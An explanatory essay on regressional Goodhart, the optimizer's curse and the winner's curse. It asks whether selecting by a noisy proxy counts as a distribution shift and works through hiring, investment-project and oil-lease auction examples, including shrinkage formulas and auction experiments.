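# Does Selecting on a Noisy Proxy Involve a Distribution Shift? Regressional Goodhart and the Optimizer's Curse

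## What it means to ask whether selection is a distribution shift

When somebody chooses among options by an imperfect score, the option with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score. Suppose a firm hires by a test. One year it tests everyone who applies, takes them all on for a trial period, and compares their scores with how well they do the job. Some people do better than they scored and others do worse, but the differences cancel, so the scores are right on average. The next year a hundred similar people apply for a single vacancy, and the firm hires the top scorer. The new employee will probably be good, but probably a good deal less good than the score predicted. If the firm hires this way for twenty years, it will be disappointed nearly every time, even though the test works as well as it did in the trial year and nobody has cheated.

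Machine learning researchers call it a distribution shift (or dataset shift) when someone checks a tool on one distribution of cases and uses it on another. It is hard to say whether this has happened to the firm. The top scorer is not a typical applicant, so the firm is using its test on a different sort of case from the ones it checked. But the top scorer is also one of the applicants, and the firm checked the test on applicants.

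### Goal, proxy and error

Let V be how well an applicant would actually do the job. V is the goal, which the firm cares about but cannot see when hiring. Let U be the applicant's test score, on the same scale as V, which the firm uses as a proxy to choose whom to hire. The error is U − V, which is positive for an applicant who had a lucky day. The base distribution is the joint distribution of U and V over all applicants, before any selection.

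Suppose ability, V, is normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the error, or luck, is independent of V and normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Scores then average 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of a hundred scores will be about 135. Because ability and luck vary equally in this population, on average half of those 35 extra points are ability and half are luck. The average V among people who score u is 100 + ½(u − 100), so if the firm hires someone who scored 135, that person's V will be about 118 on average.

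It did not choose badly, since every other applicant had a lower expected V. What went wrong is the forecast.

This shortfall has several names, because people in different fields ran into it separately. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody leans on it for control, and "Goodhart's law" has since come to cover most of the ways in which optimizing a proxy can disappoint. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted them into four:

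- regressional, where selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it;
- extremal, where selection pushes into a region in which the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds;
- causal, where the chooser's own intervention breaks the relation;
- adversarial, where another agent with different goals breaks it.

The firm's trouble is regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as the most fundamental variant and as unavoidable, because any inexact measure must part company with the goal in the tail. Like the extremal variant it needs only selection: the firm can suffer it without doing anything to its applicants. Their wording is suggestive, too. They describe the extremal variant as a movement of the distribution into new territory, and the regressional one simply as picking up noise. (Whether distribution shift is nevertheless what all four have in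 common is a dispute of its own.)

Decision analysts call the same shortfall the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. That person should expect the chosen alternative to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse is the shortfall that an auction's winner faces, because the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. Statisticians also use the name for any estimate that someone selects because it is large.

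### Three claims inside the word "shift"

"Selection causes a distribution shift" can mean at least three things, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others. For a single hire, "the distribution" is the distribution of people the firm would hire if it filled its vacancy over and over, each time from a hundred new applicants.

1. The distribution of U changes. It certainly does. Applicants average 100 on the test and hires average about 135.
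2. The distribution of V given U changes. As long as the firm looks at nothing except scores, it does not. Take everybody who ever scores 135. Some of them get the job, and some lose it to a person who scored 140 that year. What separates the two groups is how other people did on the test, which has nothing to do with their own ability, so hires who scored 135 are worth just as much, on average and in their spread, as rejected applicants who scored 135.
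3. The hires lie outside the support of the base distribution, meaning that they are cases which the base distribution could not produce. They do not, since the firm found every one of them among its applicants.

Hiring the top scorer of 100 applicants makes high scores much more common among hires than among applicants, but it cannot produce a score that had no chance of occurring among applicants. Let F(u) be the fraction of applicants who score below u. An applicant with score u gets the job if all 99 rivals score lower, which happens with probability F(u)⁹⁹. Before the test, each applicant's chance is 1 in 100. A score of u is therefore 100 × F(u)⁹⁹ times as common among hires as among applicants. This density ratio can never exceed 100.

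A change in the distribution of U that leaves the distribution of V given U the same is usually called covariate shift. We call a change in the distribution of V given U a conditional shift. By these definitions, the firm has a covariate shift but no conditional shift and no problem of support.

Selecting by score changes the distribution of U given V but not that of V given U. An example from Smith and Winkler, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, shows the difference. Three alternatives each have a true value of zero and an independent estimate, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Selection therefore raises the average estimate for options of value zero from 0 to 0.85. The average value at any given estimate stays at zero, because every option's value is zero. Someone who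 says the relation between estimate and value has shifted and someone who says it has not may both be right about this example, if they are conditioning on different variables.

### Selection in the research on dataset shift

Researchers who study dataset shift have long considered selection, mostly under the name of sample selection bias, a term from econometrics that Zadrozny recast for machine learning in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the field's vocabulary, because different authors were using the same word for incompatible things. They define dataset shift broadly, as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between the training data and the data on which the classifier will run. They distinguish shifts from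 their causes, and count selection as a cause. Which kind of shift selection causes, if any, depends on what drives it. Selection causes no shift if it depends on neither inputs nor outputs, can cause covariate shift if it depends only on the inputs, and can cause almost any kind of shift if it also depends on the output, even at fixed inputs.

Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, treats selection formally. Let P be the distribution of the population and S the event that a case is selected. The distribution of the selected sample is P conditioned on S, so any event F has probability P(F and S)/P(S). An event with probability zero in the population therefore also has probability zero in the sample. The population and the selected sample differ by a covariate shift if and only if selection is independent of the label given the features. (Tasche credits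 the "if" to Zadrozny and to Hein, and adds the "only if".) Tasche assumes a finite set of classes as labels, but the argument uses only Bayes' rule, so it also holds for a continuous V. A firm that hires by test score alone meets the condition, with the score as the feature and job performance as the label.

A firm can easily fail to meet this condition. Suppose the manager also interviews the applicants and learns something about their ability that the test misses. Among people who score 120, those who get the job are now better than those who do not, so selection alone has changed V given U. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a similar medical example, in which a model estimates the volume of a tumour from an image. If the images alone decide which patients enter the dataset, the learned association remains valid. If patients who received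 a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter it, the relation between image and volume differs between the dataset and the wider patient population. Whether selection preserves V given U therefore depends on what the selector could see.

This literature fits the hiring case awkwardly because it usually deals with the reverse problem, in which a classifier is trained on the selected sample and must then work on the whole population. A lender, for instance, learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved, but wants to predict default for everyone. The lender is in a worse position than the firm, which tested and tried out everybody before narrowing its attention to a few. If the lender's old rule rejected every applicant of some kind, the lender has no data on whether such applicants default.

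A more minor issue is that the classification can depend on a convention about causes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the name covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the output. Ability causes test scores, so the firm's shift is not a covariate shift under their definition. In problems where the output is the cause, they look at the distribution of V and the distribution of U given V. Selection by score changes both, which puts it in a class of shifts that they set aside as so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Yet the firm can solve its problem with one line of algebra, because it knows its own selection rule. Tasche's definition has no causal condition, and the calculation doesn't require one.

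### Which fact the firm checked

So far the question has been whether two distributions differ. The firm has a narrower worry, which is whether the thing it found out in the trial year is still true of the people it hires. That depends on what it found out. Call the specific fact that somebody checked on the base distribution the validated claim. "We validated the test" could stand for several quite different claims, and selection treats them differently. With the numbers from before, and with the top tenth of scorers in place of a single winner so that a correlation is easy to picture:

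| Fact about the test | All applicants | Top tenth by score |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (U − V) | 0 | about 12 |
| Correlation between U and V | 0.71 | about 0.38 |
| Average V among people who score 125 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Selecting the top tenth raises the average error from zero to twelve points. It also roughly halves the correlation between score and ability, because the people selected differ little in their scores while their abilities still vary a lot around what the scores would predict. A firm that had validated the original average error or correlation would find that it didn't hold for the people it picked. The average V at each score, however, is unchanged.

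The firm's mistake is understandable, since zero average error sounds like the property one would want, and two zero-error properties are easy to confuse. The test is unbiased in the sense that people of a given ability have an average score equal to that ability. But the average ability of people with a given score equals that score only at 100. For scores above 100, average ability is lower than the score, and for scores below 100 it is higher. This discrepancy was already present among all the applicants in the trial year, but it cancelled out of the average. Selecting the top scorers removes the half of the population whose errors offset theirs.

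The average V at each score is therefore more informative than the mean error or the correlation, and unlike them it still holds after selection. The firm can use it to replace each score with a forecast, so that 135 becomes 117.5. These forecasts are calibrated, meaning that people with a forecast of x are worth x on average. Abram Demski, in the LessWrong post *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, describes the requirement as the absence of any systematic correction, up or down, that one could make by looking at the expected value alone. The post withdraws Demski's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional Goodhart. Overcoming it depends mostly on calibration, and a Bayesian's forecasts need not be calibrated if the prior is wrong.

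The stronger claim is also harder to check. In a trial year with a hundred applicants, the expected number who score 135 or more is less than one. There is about an even chance that the firm has never seen such a person at work, and if it has, it has probably seen only one. Either way, the firm has to estimate what a score of 135 is worth by fitting a line to the scores around 100 and extending it. Demski similarly cautions that calibration learned from experience offers little protection at extreme values rarely seen before, which is why it does not deal with extremal Goodhart. Tasche notes the same gap in mathematical terms, since an event with a tiny probability under the base distribution counts as possible, though in practice it may look impossible. The top scorer is within the support of that distribution, but the firm has little or no data on similar people.

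### The two usual answers

The standard definition supports the view that selection on a noisy proxy is a distribution shift, because the joint distribution of U and V differs between applicants and hires, and the definition requires only such a difference. The view also fits the firm's experience of a typical symptom of shift, a test that passed its check and then gave wrong numbers in use. Selection can be the cause of a shift, and researchers on dataset shift have always listed it among the main causes.

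The other answer is that selection is mere conditioning. The LessWrong post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* takes this approach in practice. It models optimization as selecting for high values of the goal plus an independent error, and derives the results from the distributions of those two quantities alone, without introducing a second population. Similarly, someone who knew the base distribution could have calculated in advance that the firm's top scorer would be worth about 118. People who prefer this description tend to think "shift" should mean that the world differs from what one measured, as it would if the firm opened an office abroad and tested people from other schools. If looking at any subset counted as a shift, so would looking up the tall people in a table of heights and weights, and the term would no longer be useful as a warning.

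A defender of "shift" can reply that a difference still exists even if it can be calculated in advance, and that many textbook covariate shifts can be calculated in advance too. That seems right, but it doesn't address the other side's worry about what the word is for. The choice of word also tends to influence the remedy. A firm that believes it faces a shift will want new data on how top scorers turn out, while a firm that believes it has only conditioned on the score will use the trial year's records to work out what a score of 135 indicated all along.

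## Choosing the best of several projects by their estimates

In their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler consider an executive whose analysts have studied several possible investments and recommend the one with the highest estimated value. The work looks careful and fair, but she feels she shouldn't quite believe the estimate. Smith and Winkler ask whether she is right and, if so, how much she should lower it.

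Smith and Winkler's model has n alternatives, each with a true value V and an estimate U. They define the true value of a risky investment as the expected value that the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate is the value the analysts reach on a limited budget, say $50,000 when the full calculation would cost millions. The company's eventual earnings vary randomly around V, so the executive never sees V. She sees only the gap between the outcome and the estimate, which Smith and Winkler call postdecision surprise. Over many decisions, this gap averages out to the average of V − U for the alternatives she chose.

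They assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each one equals its project's true value on average, whatever the true values are. An executive who chose a project at random would then have an average surprise of zero.

### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

Hold the true values fixed. Let "pick" be the alternative with the highest estimate and "best" the one with the highest true value. Then

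U(pick) − V(pick) ≥ U(pick) − V(best) ≥ U(best) − V(best).

The first step holds because the best alternative is worth at least as much as the pick, and the second because the pick has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because noise in the estimates doesn't affect which alternative is best, and the estimate for that alternative is unbiased. The disappointment, on the left-hand side, therefore averages zero or more. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that this average is exactly zero only if the best alternative is certain to have the highest estimate. The argument doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or equally noisy estimates.

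When the alternatives have identical values, the executive's expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two alternatives, 0.85 with three (as in the previous section's example), 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It grows slowly after that, and the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty. Smith and Winkler call identical values the worst case in a sense, because even perfect estimates could not tell the alternatives apart. The executive also cannot choose wrongly in this case, so all of her disappointment comes from the forecast.

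They then pulled the true values apart. With three alternatives and an error standard deviation of one, the results were these:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment as first printed | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The corrected column comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published after a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed that the printed numbers were wrong. The correction attributes them to a simulation error but doesn't specify it. The error may have been subtracting the value of the *best* alternative from the top estimate, instead of the value of the alternative picked, since this gives numbers within about a hundredth of the misprinted ones. When the true values are 1 apart,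 the top estimate averages about 1.22, which is only 0.22 more than the best alternative is worth. But the executive picks a worse alternative 27% of the time, so her pick is worth about 0.68 on average.

Errors cause less disappointment on average when the estimates share them. Analysts who compare several ways of developing one oil field will probably use the same guess about how much oil is there, and a guess that is too high will raise every estimate. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the executive will pick one that is. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero.

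### Ten projects and two kinds of average

In these examples the true values are fixed numbers. The executive doesn't know the true values of her projects, but she may know how such values tend to vary. Suppose she has ten projects from a population in which V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of V with the same distribution. The estimates then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages about 2.18. The project with that estimate is worth about 1.09 on average.

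Choosing by the estimates works pretty well. A project picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and one picked by someone who could see the true values would be worth 1.54. By using the study, the executive gets about 70% of that 1.54. She goes wrong only if she budgets for the estimated 2.18.

That would repeat the hiring firm's mistake. E[U | V] is the average estimate among projects with a given true value V, and E[V | U] is the average true value among projects with a given estimate U. The analysts promised that E[U | V] = V, but the executive needs E[V | U], because she knows only the estimates when she decides. Smith and Winkler describe this as a matter of "proper conditioning". In this population, E[V | U] = U/2.

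The two averages differ because ordinary projects are much more common than excellent ones. Among projects with an estimate of 2, some are worth 1 and had an error of +1, while others are worth 3 and had an error of −1. Errors of +1 and −1 are equally common, but projects worth 1 are about 55 times as common as projects worth 3. An estimate of 2 is therefore much more likely to be too high than too low.

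Even better analysts could not supply estimates that are unbiased in both senses unless the estimates were perfect. If E[U | V] = V, then the average of UV equals the average of V². If also E[V | U] = U, then the average of UV equals the average of U². The average of (U − V)² is the average of U² minus twice the average of UV plus the average of V², so it is zero and the estimates have no error.

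An estimate can be unbiased in the second sense but not the first, so asking analysts for "unbiased" estimates is ambiguous. Suppose the analysts can calculate exactly what a project will earn from contracts already signed, and know only that later contracts are worth nothing on average and are unrelated to the existing ones. If their estimate counts only the signed contracts, then V is U plus an independent amount that averages zero, and E[V | U] = U. An executive who picks the project with the highest estimate doesn't need to correct that estimate. The estimates are still biased in the first sense, because projects that turn out very well tend to be ones whose later contracts went well, and their estimates were too low.

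### What being chosen says about a project

E[V | U] describes all projects with a given estimate, but the executive cares about the ones she chooses. This distinction made no difference in the hiring example, because hires who scored 135 were worth as much as rejected applicants with the same score.

The proof needs the projects to be independent, meaning that the value and error of one carry no information about those of another. The executive chooses a project with estimate u if the other nine estimates are all below u, which depends only on the other nine projects. So, given U = u, the event that she chooses it is independent of its V:

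P(V ≤ v and chosen | U = u) = P(V ≤ v | U = u) × P(chosen | U = u).

Dividing both sides by P(chosen | U = u) gives

P(V ≤ v | U = u and chosen) = P(V ≤ v | U = u).

This applies to the whole distribution of V given U, including its average, and it doesn't require any variable to be normally distributed. In the terms of the previous section, there is no conditional shift.

Selection changes the distribution of U. With ten projects instead of a hundred applicants, the density ratio is 10 × F(u)⁹. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, works out where such a ratio passes one. For ten projects, this is at about the 77th percentile, an estimate of roughly 1.1. Estimates above that point become up to ten times more common, and those below it become rarer. Averaging U/2 over the new distribution gives 1.09, so the shift in U accounts for all of the change in V.

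Statisticians have found this result disturbing and call it Dawid's selection paradox. A Bayesian draws the same conclusion about a treatment whether she chose to look at it in advance or chose it because it had the best result. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, simulated a laboratory that tests ten drug compounds at a time, with a measurement error twice as large as the spread in the compounds' true effects. In 500 runs he took one of the ten compounds at random, and in another 500 he took the one with the highest measurement. The second group had higher measurements and higher true effects. But when he fitted a line predicting true effect from measured effect, the slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners, compared with a theoretical value of 0.2 for both.

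The right markdown for a given estimate does not depend on the number of rivals. A project with an estimate of 2.18 is worth 1.09 on average whether it beat nine rivals, beat 999, or was the only project considered. Disappointment grows with the number of alternatives only because the highest of a thousand estimates is usually higher than the highest of ten, and a higher estimate needs a larger markdown.

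Senn's explanation is that someone who knows the distribution of V has in effect already compared the project with the entire population, so seeing nine more members adds nothing. Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. In a second simulation, he drew the compounds in families, each with its own unknown average. The two lines then differed, because the rivals' results now gave information about the winner too, as rival bids in an auction often do.

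### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend ranking projects by the average value of V given the estimates, instead of by U. The executive calculates this average by using Bayes' rule to combine a prior distribution for the true values with a description of how noisy the estimates are.

For normal distributions the calculation is short. Let V have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the error be independent of V with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Define k = τ²/(τ² + σ²), the proportion of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between projects. Now consider the quantity

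R = V − m − k(U − m).

The covariance of V with U is τ² and the variance of U is τ² + σ², so the covariance of R with U is τ² − k(τ² + σ²), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. R therefore has the same average at every value of U, and that average is zero. Hence

E[V | U = u] = m + k(u − m).

This shrinkage formula moves each estimate towards the population mean, and moves noisier estimates further. Given U, the variance of V is (1 − k)τ². For the ten projects k is ½, so an estimate of 2.18 becomes a forecast of 1.09 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Such a project has about a 6% chance of being worth 2.18 or more, and the same chance of being worse than the average project.

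Forecasts of this kind do not lead to disappointment on average. Whichever project the executive picks after seeing the estimates, its average value given those estimates is its forecast, so the average surprise is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this proof and a second one, which it notes is missing from Smith and Winkler's paper. The second proof shows that picking the project with the highest forecast is at least as good on average as picking the one with the highest raw estimate, because the first project's forecast is at least as high as the second's and forecasts are right on average.

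If the executive has the right m, τ and σ, choosing the project with the highest adjusted estimate does not bring the disappointment back. Each adjusted estimate is the average of V given all the original estimates, and choosing on the basis of those estimates cannot change an average that already takes them into account. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates, so choosing the highest of them should cause the same problem. It would if the adjusted estimates were merely unbiased in the analysts' sense. With a wrong prior, the disappointment can also return.

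When every estimate is equally noisy, the formula doesn't change the ranking, because it applies the same increasing function to all of them. The executive picks the same project but expects less of it. The formula can still change her decision if she has an outside option. If she could put the money into something safe worth 1.5, she would choose the project if she went by its raw estimate of 2.18, but not if she used the forecast of 1.09.

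### When some estimates are noisier than others

When the estimates are unequally noisy, shrinkage can change which project is the best choice. In the same population, with m = 0 and τ = 1, suppose one project has an estimate of 2.0 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 2.5 with an error standard deviation of 1. For the first, k is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the forecast is 1.6. For the second, k is ½, and the forecast is 1.25. The first project is the better choice despite its lower estimate, and the second would have needed an estimate of 3.2 to match its forecast.

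Another commenter on the LessWrong post illustrated the same thing with a game that has no known prior. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with its true count plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box's label, 50, is exact because its dice were one-sided. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their dice were twenty-sided, and their labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A player who picks the box labeled 60 therefore gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

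A player could have noticed the problem from the printed numbers. The difference between two twenty-sided dice has a standard deviation of about 8.2, and the nine printed numbers have one of about 8.5. Dice alone would produce nearly all of that variation, so the real differences between the boxes are probably small. These figures give a rough estimate of 0.07 for k. The nine numbers average 48.6, so the 60 shrinks to about 49, which makes the exact box narrowly the better choice. But nine boxes are too few to estimate a spread reliably. Smith and Winkler propose a more careful version of this method, a hierarchical model in which the estimates help determine the average they are shrunk towards.

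Unequal noise also makes it easier to mistakenly infer a conditional shift. Suppose the executive ranks projects by forecast, and an auditor later sees only the raw estimates in the records. Among projects with an estimate of 2.5, those with more precise estimates had higher forecasts and were chosen more often. The chosen projects with that estimate are therefore worth more on average than all projects with that estimate, and the auditor might conclude that selection changed the relation between U and V. The difference disappears if the auditor compares projects with both the same estimate and the same noise.

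### Doing without a prior

Ben-Haim objects that the executive may have no idea where to get the distributions the Bayesian remedy requires. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a way around this, which is to make two independent estimates of every project, choose by the first and forecast with the second. Errors in the second estimate don't affect the choice, so they still average zero for the chosen project.

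Using only half of the work to choose lowers the average value of the chosen project. Suppose the analysts in the ten-project example split their work into two halves, each producing an estimate with an error variance of 2, so that the average of the two has the original error variance of 1. An executive who chooses by the first half alone gets a project worth about 0.89 on average, compared with 1.09 if she had used all of the work. She loses 0.2 in value, but the second half gives her a forecast that is right on average and needs no prior.

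Ben-Haim prefers a different criterion. The executive sets the lowest value she would accept, then picks the project whose estimate could be off by the most, relative to its own noise, before the true value falls below that minimum. If her minimum is 1, the project with an estimate of 2.0 and noise of 0.5 can tolerate an error of 2 units of its noise, and the one with an estimate of 2.5 and noise of 1 can tolerate 1.5, so she picks the first. If her minimum is 1.8, the first can tolerate 0.4 and the second 0.7, so she picks the second. Her choice switches at a minimum of 1.5. She can rank the projects this way without a prior, but she can't work out what value to expect from the one she picks.

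## Winning an auction with the highest estimate

The executive had one estimate for each of ten projects, whereas ten oil companies bidding to drill on the same tract of seabed have ten estimates of a single value. Each company's geologists estimate what the tract is worth, the company submits a sealed bid somewhat below that estimate, and the highest bid wins. Economists call this a common-value auction because the oil is worth about the same to whichever company pumps it.

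The winner's curse got its name in bidding for oil leases. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, the Atlantic Refining Company went to a sale of leases in the Gulf of Mexico in the early 1960s, won virtually everything it had bid on, and was short of money for the next couple of years. Its management asked the research department for help, and in 1971 three of the people who worked on the problem, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, published their explanation that the company with the most optimistic geologists tends to win. *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) quotes their hypothesis and supports it with a more general model. The original hypothesis already allows for estimates that are right on average for the tracts a company bids on but too high for the tracts it wins.

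### From the Gulf of Mexico to a jar of pennies

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reviews the evidence in the 1971 paper. The Gulf seemed to hold plenty of oil, but since 1950 it had paid the industry "something less than the local credit union". Serious bidders for the same tract also disagreed widely, with the highest bid commonly five to ten times the lowest. At a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

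As Thaler says, these figures are consistent with a winner's curse but don't prove that anyone behaved irrationally. Later studies of how the leases turned out disagreed. Walter Mead and two colleagues calculated an average loss of about $192,000 per lease on 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied the same sales with different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, and concluded that the companies had made money. Even so, Thaler reports, they found that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding lower. They also found that companies lost money on average on tracts with seven or more bidders. That looks like the curse, but they preferred the explanation that the companies may not have expected so much competition, since most tracts drew fewer than six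 bids.

Overpayment is easier to identify when the experimenter knows the true value. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran auctions with 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four lots: 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips counted as four cents each, and 400 small ones counted as two cents each. Every lot was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. For each lot, students wrote down a bid, a best estimate of the value and a range they were 90% sure contained it. The closest estimate won a $2 prize. The students knew the size of their bidding group, which varied from 4 to 26, and heard no results until the end.

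They guessed low, at $5.13 on average, which should have protected them. But the winning bid averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. (These winners are partly hypothetical. Bazerman and Samuelson didn't form actual groups, but averaged the highest bid over every group of the right size that the class could have supplied.)

The students mostly ignored their own uncertainty and the number of rivals, both of which should have made them cautious. Other things being equal, a student whose 90% range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less, and the number of rivals had no significant effect on individual bids. The average winning bid, however, rose by about 18 cents with each additional bidder. The 18-cent figure is rough because a few wildly high bids strongly affected the averages.

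### What a bidder can infer from winning

A company that wins a common-value auction learns something beyond its own estimate, because its rivals were estimating the same tract and all their estimates were lower. This differs from the choice among independent projects, where beating the other nine revealed nothing about the winner beyond its estimate.

In the earlier example, the highest of ten project estimates averaged 2.18, and the project with that estimate was worth half as much on average. Suppose instead that all ten estimates are of one tract, with errors drawn from the same distribution as before. The highest estimate then averages 1.54, and the tract is worth 0 on average, like any other tract. The executive's remedy of halving the highest estimate would give an average forecast of 0.77, which is still too high.

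Kagel and Levin's *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001) gives an exact correction for a simple case. Each of n bidders has an estimate U equal to V plus an independent error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a. Before seeing any estimate, a bidder considers all values of V in a very wide range equally likely (a flat prior). All the bidders mark down their estimates in the same way, so the bidder with the highest estimate wins.

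If a bidder knows only its own estimate, u, then V is equally likely to be anywhere between u − a and u + a. The average of V is therefore u, and the estimate needs no shrinkage. The earlier proof that noisy estimates can't be unbiased in both senses doesn't apply here, because it used the average of V², which is infinite under a flat prior. If the range of possible values has ends, estimates near the ends do need correcting.

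Now suppose this bidder wins. If the tract is worth v, the probability that any one rival's estimate is below u is

t = (u − v + a)/(2a),

and the probability that all n − 1 of them are below u is tⁿ⁻¹. Before the auction, v is uniform between u − a and u + a, so t is uniform between 0 and 1. Weighting each t by the probability of winning gives it a density of n tⁿ⁻¹, and the average of t becomes n/(n + 1). Since v = u + a − 2at,

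E[V | U = u, won] = u + a − 2an/(n + 1) = u − a(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The winner's expected error is therefore a(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.6a with four bidders and 0.75a with seven. The bidder's markdown depends on the number of rivals, unlike the executive's markdown for a given estimate. Capen and his colleagues asked how a company should feel after winning a tract against 50 others, and answered "Ill". In this model, the company's expected error would be 0.96a, close to the maximum of a.

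### One estimate or all four

Suppose four companies bid on each tract and a is $20 million. One company checks its geologists' estimates against the eventual value of every tract it bid on, including the ones it lost, and finds that the tracts they estimated at $100 million were worth $100 million on average. In the hiring and project examples, selection did not change the average V at a given U. Here it does, and the tracts that the company estimated at $100 million and won are worth only $88 million on average.

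From its own estimate alone, the company would consider every value from $80 million to $120 million equally likely. Compared with that even distribution, the tracts it wins with that estimate are four times as likely to be worth about $80 million, half as likely to be worth about $100 million, and almost never worth about $120 million. If the company models only its own estimate and the value, this difference is a conditional shift.

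We can also see that V given U must have changed by looking at V alone. The errors don't depend on how good the tract is, so a company that wins a quarter of its auctions wins a quarter of the good tracts and a quarter of the bad ones, and the values of the tracts it wins have the same distribution as the values of all the tracts. But its estimates are higher than usual for the tracts it wins. If the relation between estimate and value had stayed the same, the values would have been higher too.

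An analyst who could see all four estimates would know that V is between the highest estimate minus a and the lowest estimate plus a, because no error is larger than a. V is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, so its average is halfway between the highest and lowest estimates. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) uses the same rule for auctions in which bidders can infer their rivals' estimates. If the highest estimate is $100 million and the lowest is $84 million, the tract is worth $92 million on average. This is true whichever company made the highest estimate, and learning who won adds no information, because the four estimates already determine the winner. Looking only at the auctions that one company won makes some sets of four estimates more common and others impossible, but it doesn't change the distribution of V given the four estimates.

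Whether there is a conditional shift depends on which variables are in the model. Tasche's condition for a covariate shift is that selection is independent of the label given the features. This holds if the features are all four estimates and fails if the only feature is the company's own estimate. Both descriptions give the same numbers. When a company wins with an estimate of $100 million, the lowest estimate averages $76 million, and halfway between them is $88 million.

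The choice of variables matters in practice because a company in a sealed-bid auction can't see the other three estimates when it bids, so it can't apply the analyst's rule, even though the rule is correct. It can instead work out what the tract would be worth on average if the company won against three rivals with this estimate, and base its bid on that. It could check the answer against its own past wins, because the answer already takes winning into account.

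A buyer can fall into the same trap without any rival bidders. Thaler describes a problem devised by Samuelson and Bazerman, in which a buyer makes an offer for a firm that is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer that is at least as high. An offer of $60 loses money on average, even though the firm's value to the buyer averages $75 a share across all the possibilities. The owners accept $60 only if the firm is worth $60 or less to them, so when they accept, it is worth an average of $30 to them and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. Selection here depends directly on V, so no information about estimates would turn this into a covariate shift. When 69 students tried the problem 20 times each, with money at stake and feedback after every round, only five learned to bid a dollar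 or less.

### When bidders change what they do

In all of these calculations the bidders' habits stay fixed. In reality, companies that notice the curse start bidding differently.

Kagel and Levin separate two reasons to bid below an estimate. With four bidders and an estimate of $100 million, a company has to bid $12 million less just to break even on average. To make a profit, their model justifies lowering the bid by a further 2a/(n + 1), or $8 million. If all four companies follow this strategy, the winner pays $80 million for a tract worth $88 million on average, so it makes money even though the tract is worth $12 million less than it estimated. Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse, one in which the winner loses money and a milder one in which the prize is worth less than the estimate. Bidding lower can prevent the loss, but if all bidders lower their bids by the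 same amount, the gap between the winner's estimate and the prize's value stays the same.

People can learn to do this, though slowly. Kagel describes experiments with uniform errors, in which bidders saw the results after every auction. In the first nine auctions, first-time participants who won lost $2.57 on average, while the equilibrium strategy would have earned them $1.90. People who had taken part before made an average profit of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, but lost $0.54 in groups of six or seven, because they bid more aggressively when they should have been more careful. Very experienced bidders avoided most of the losses. Oil companies may have learned a similar lesson in some sales. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* reports that individual firms bid lower against more competitors when tract values were very uncertain.

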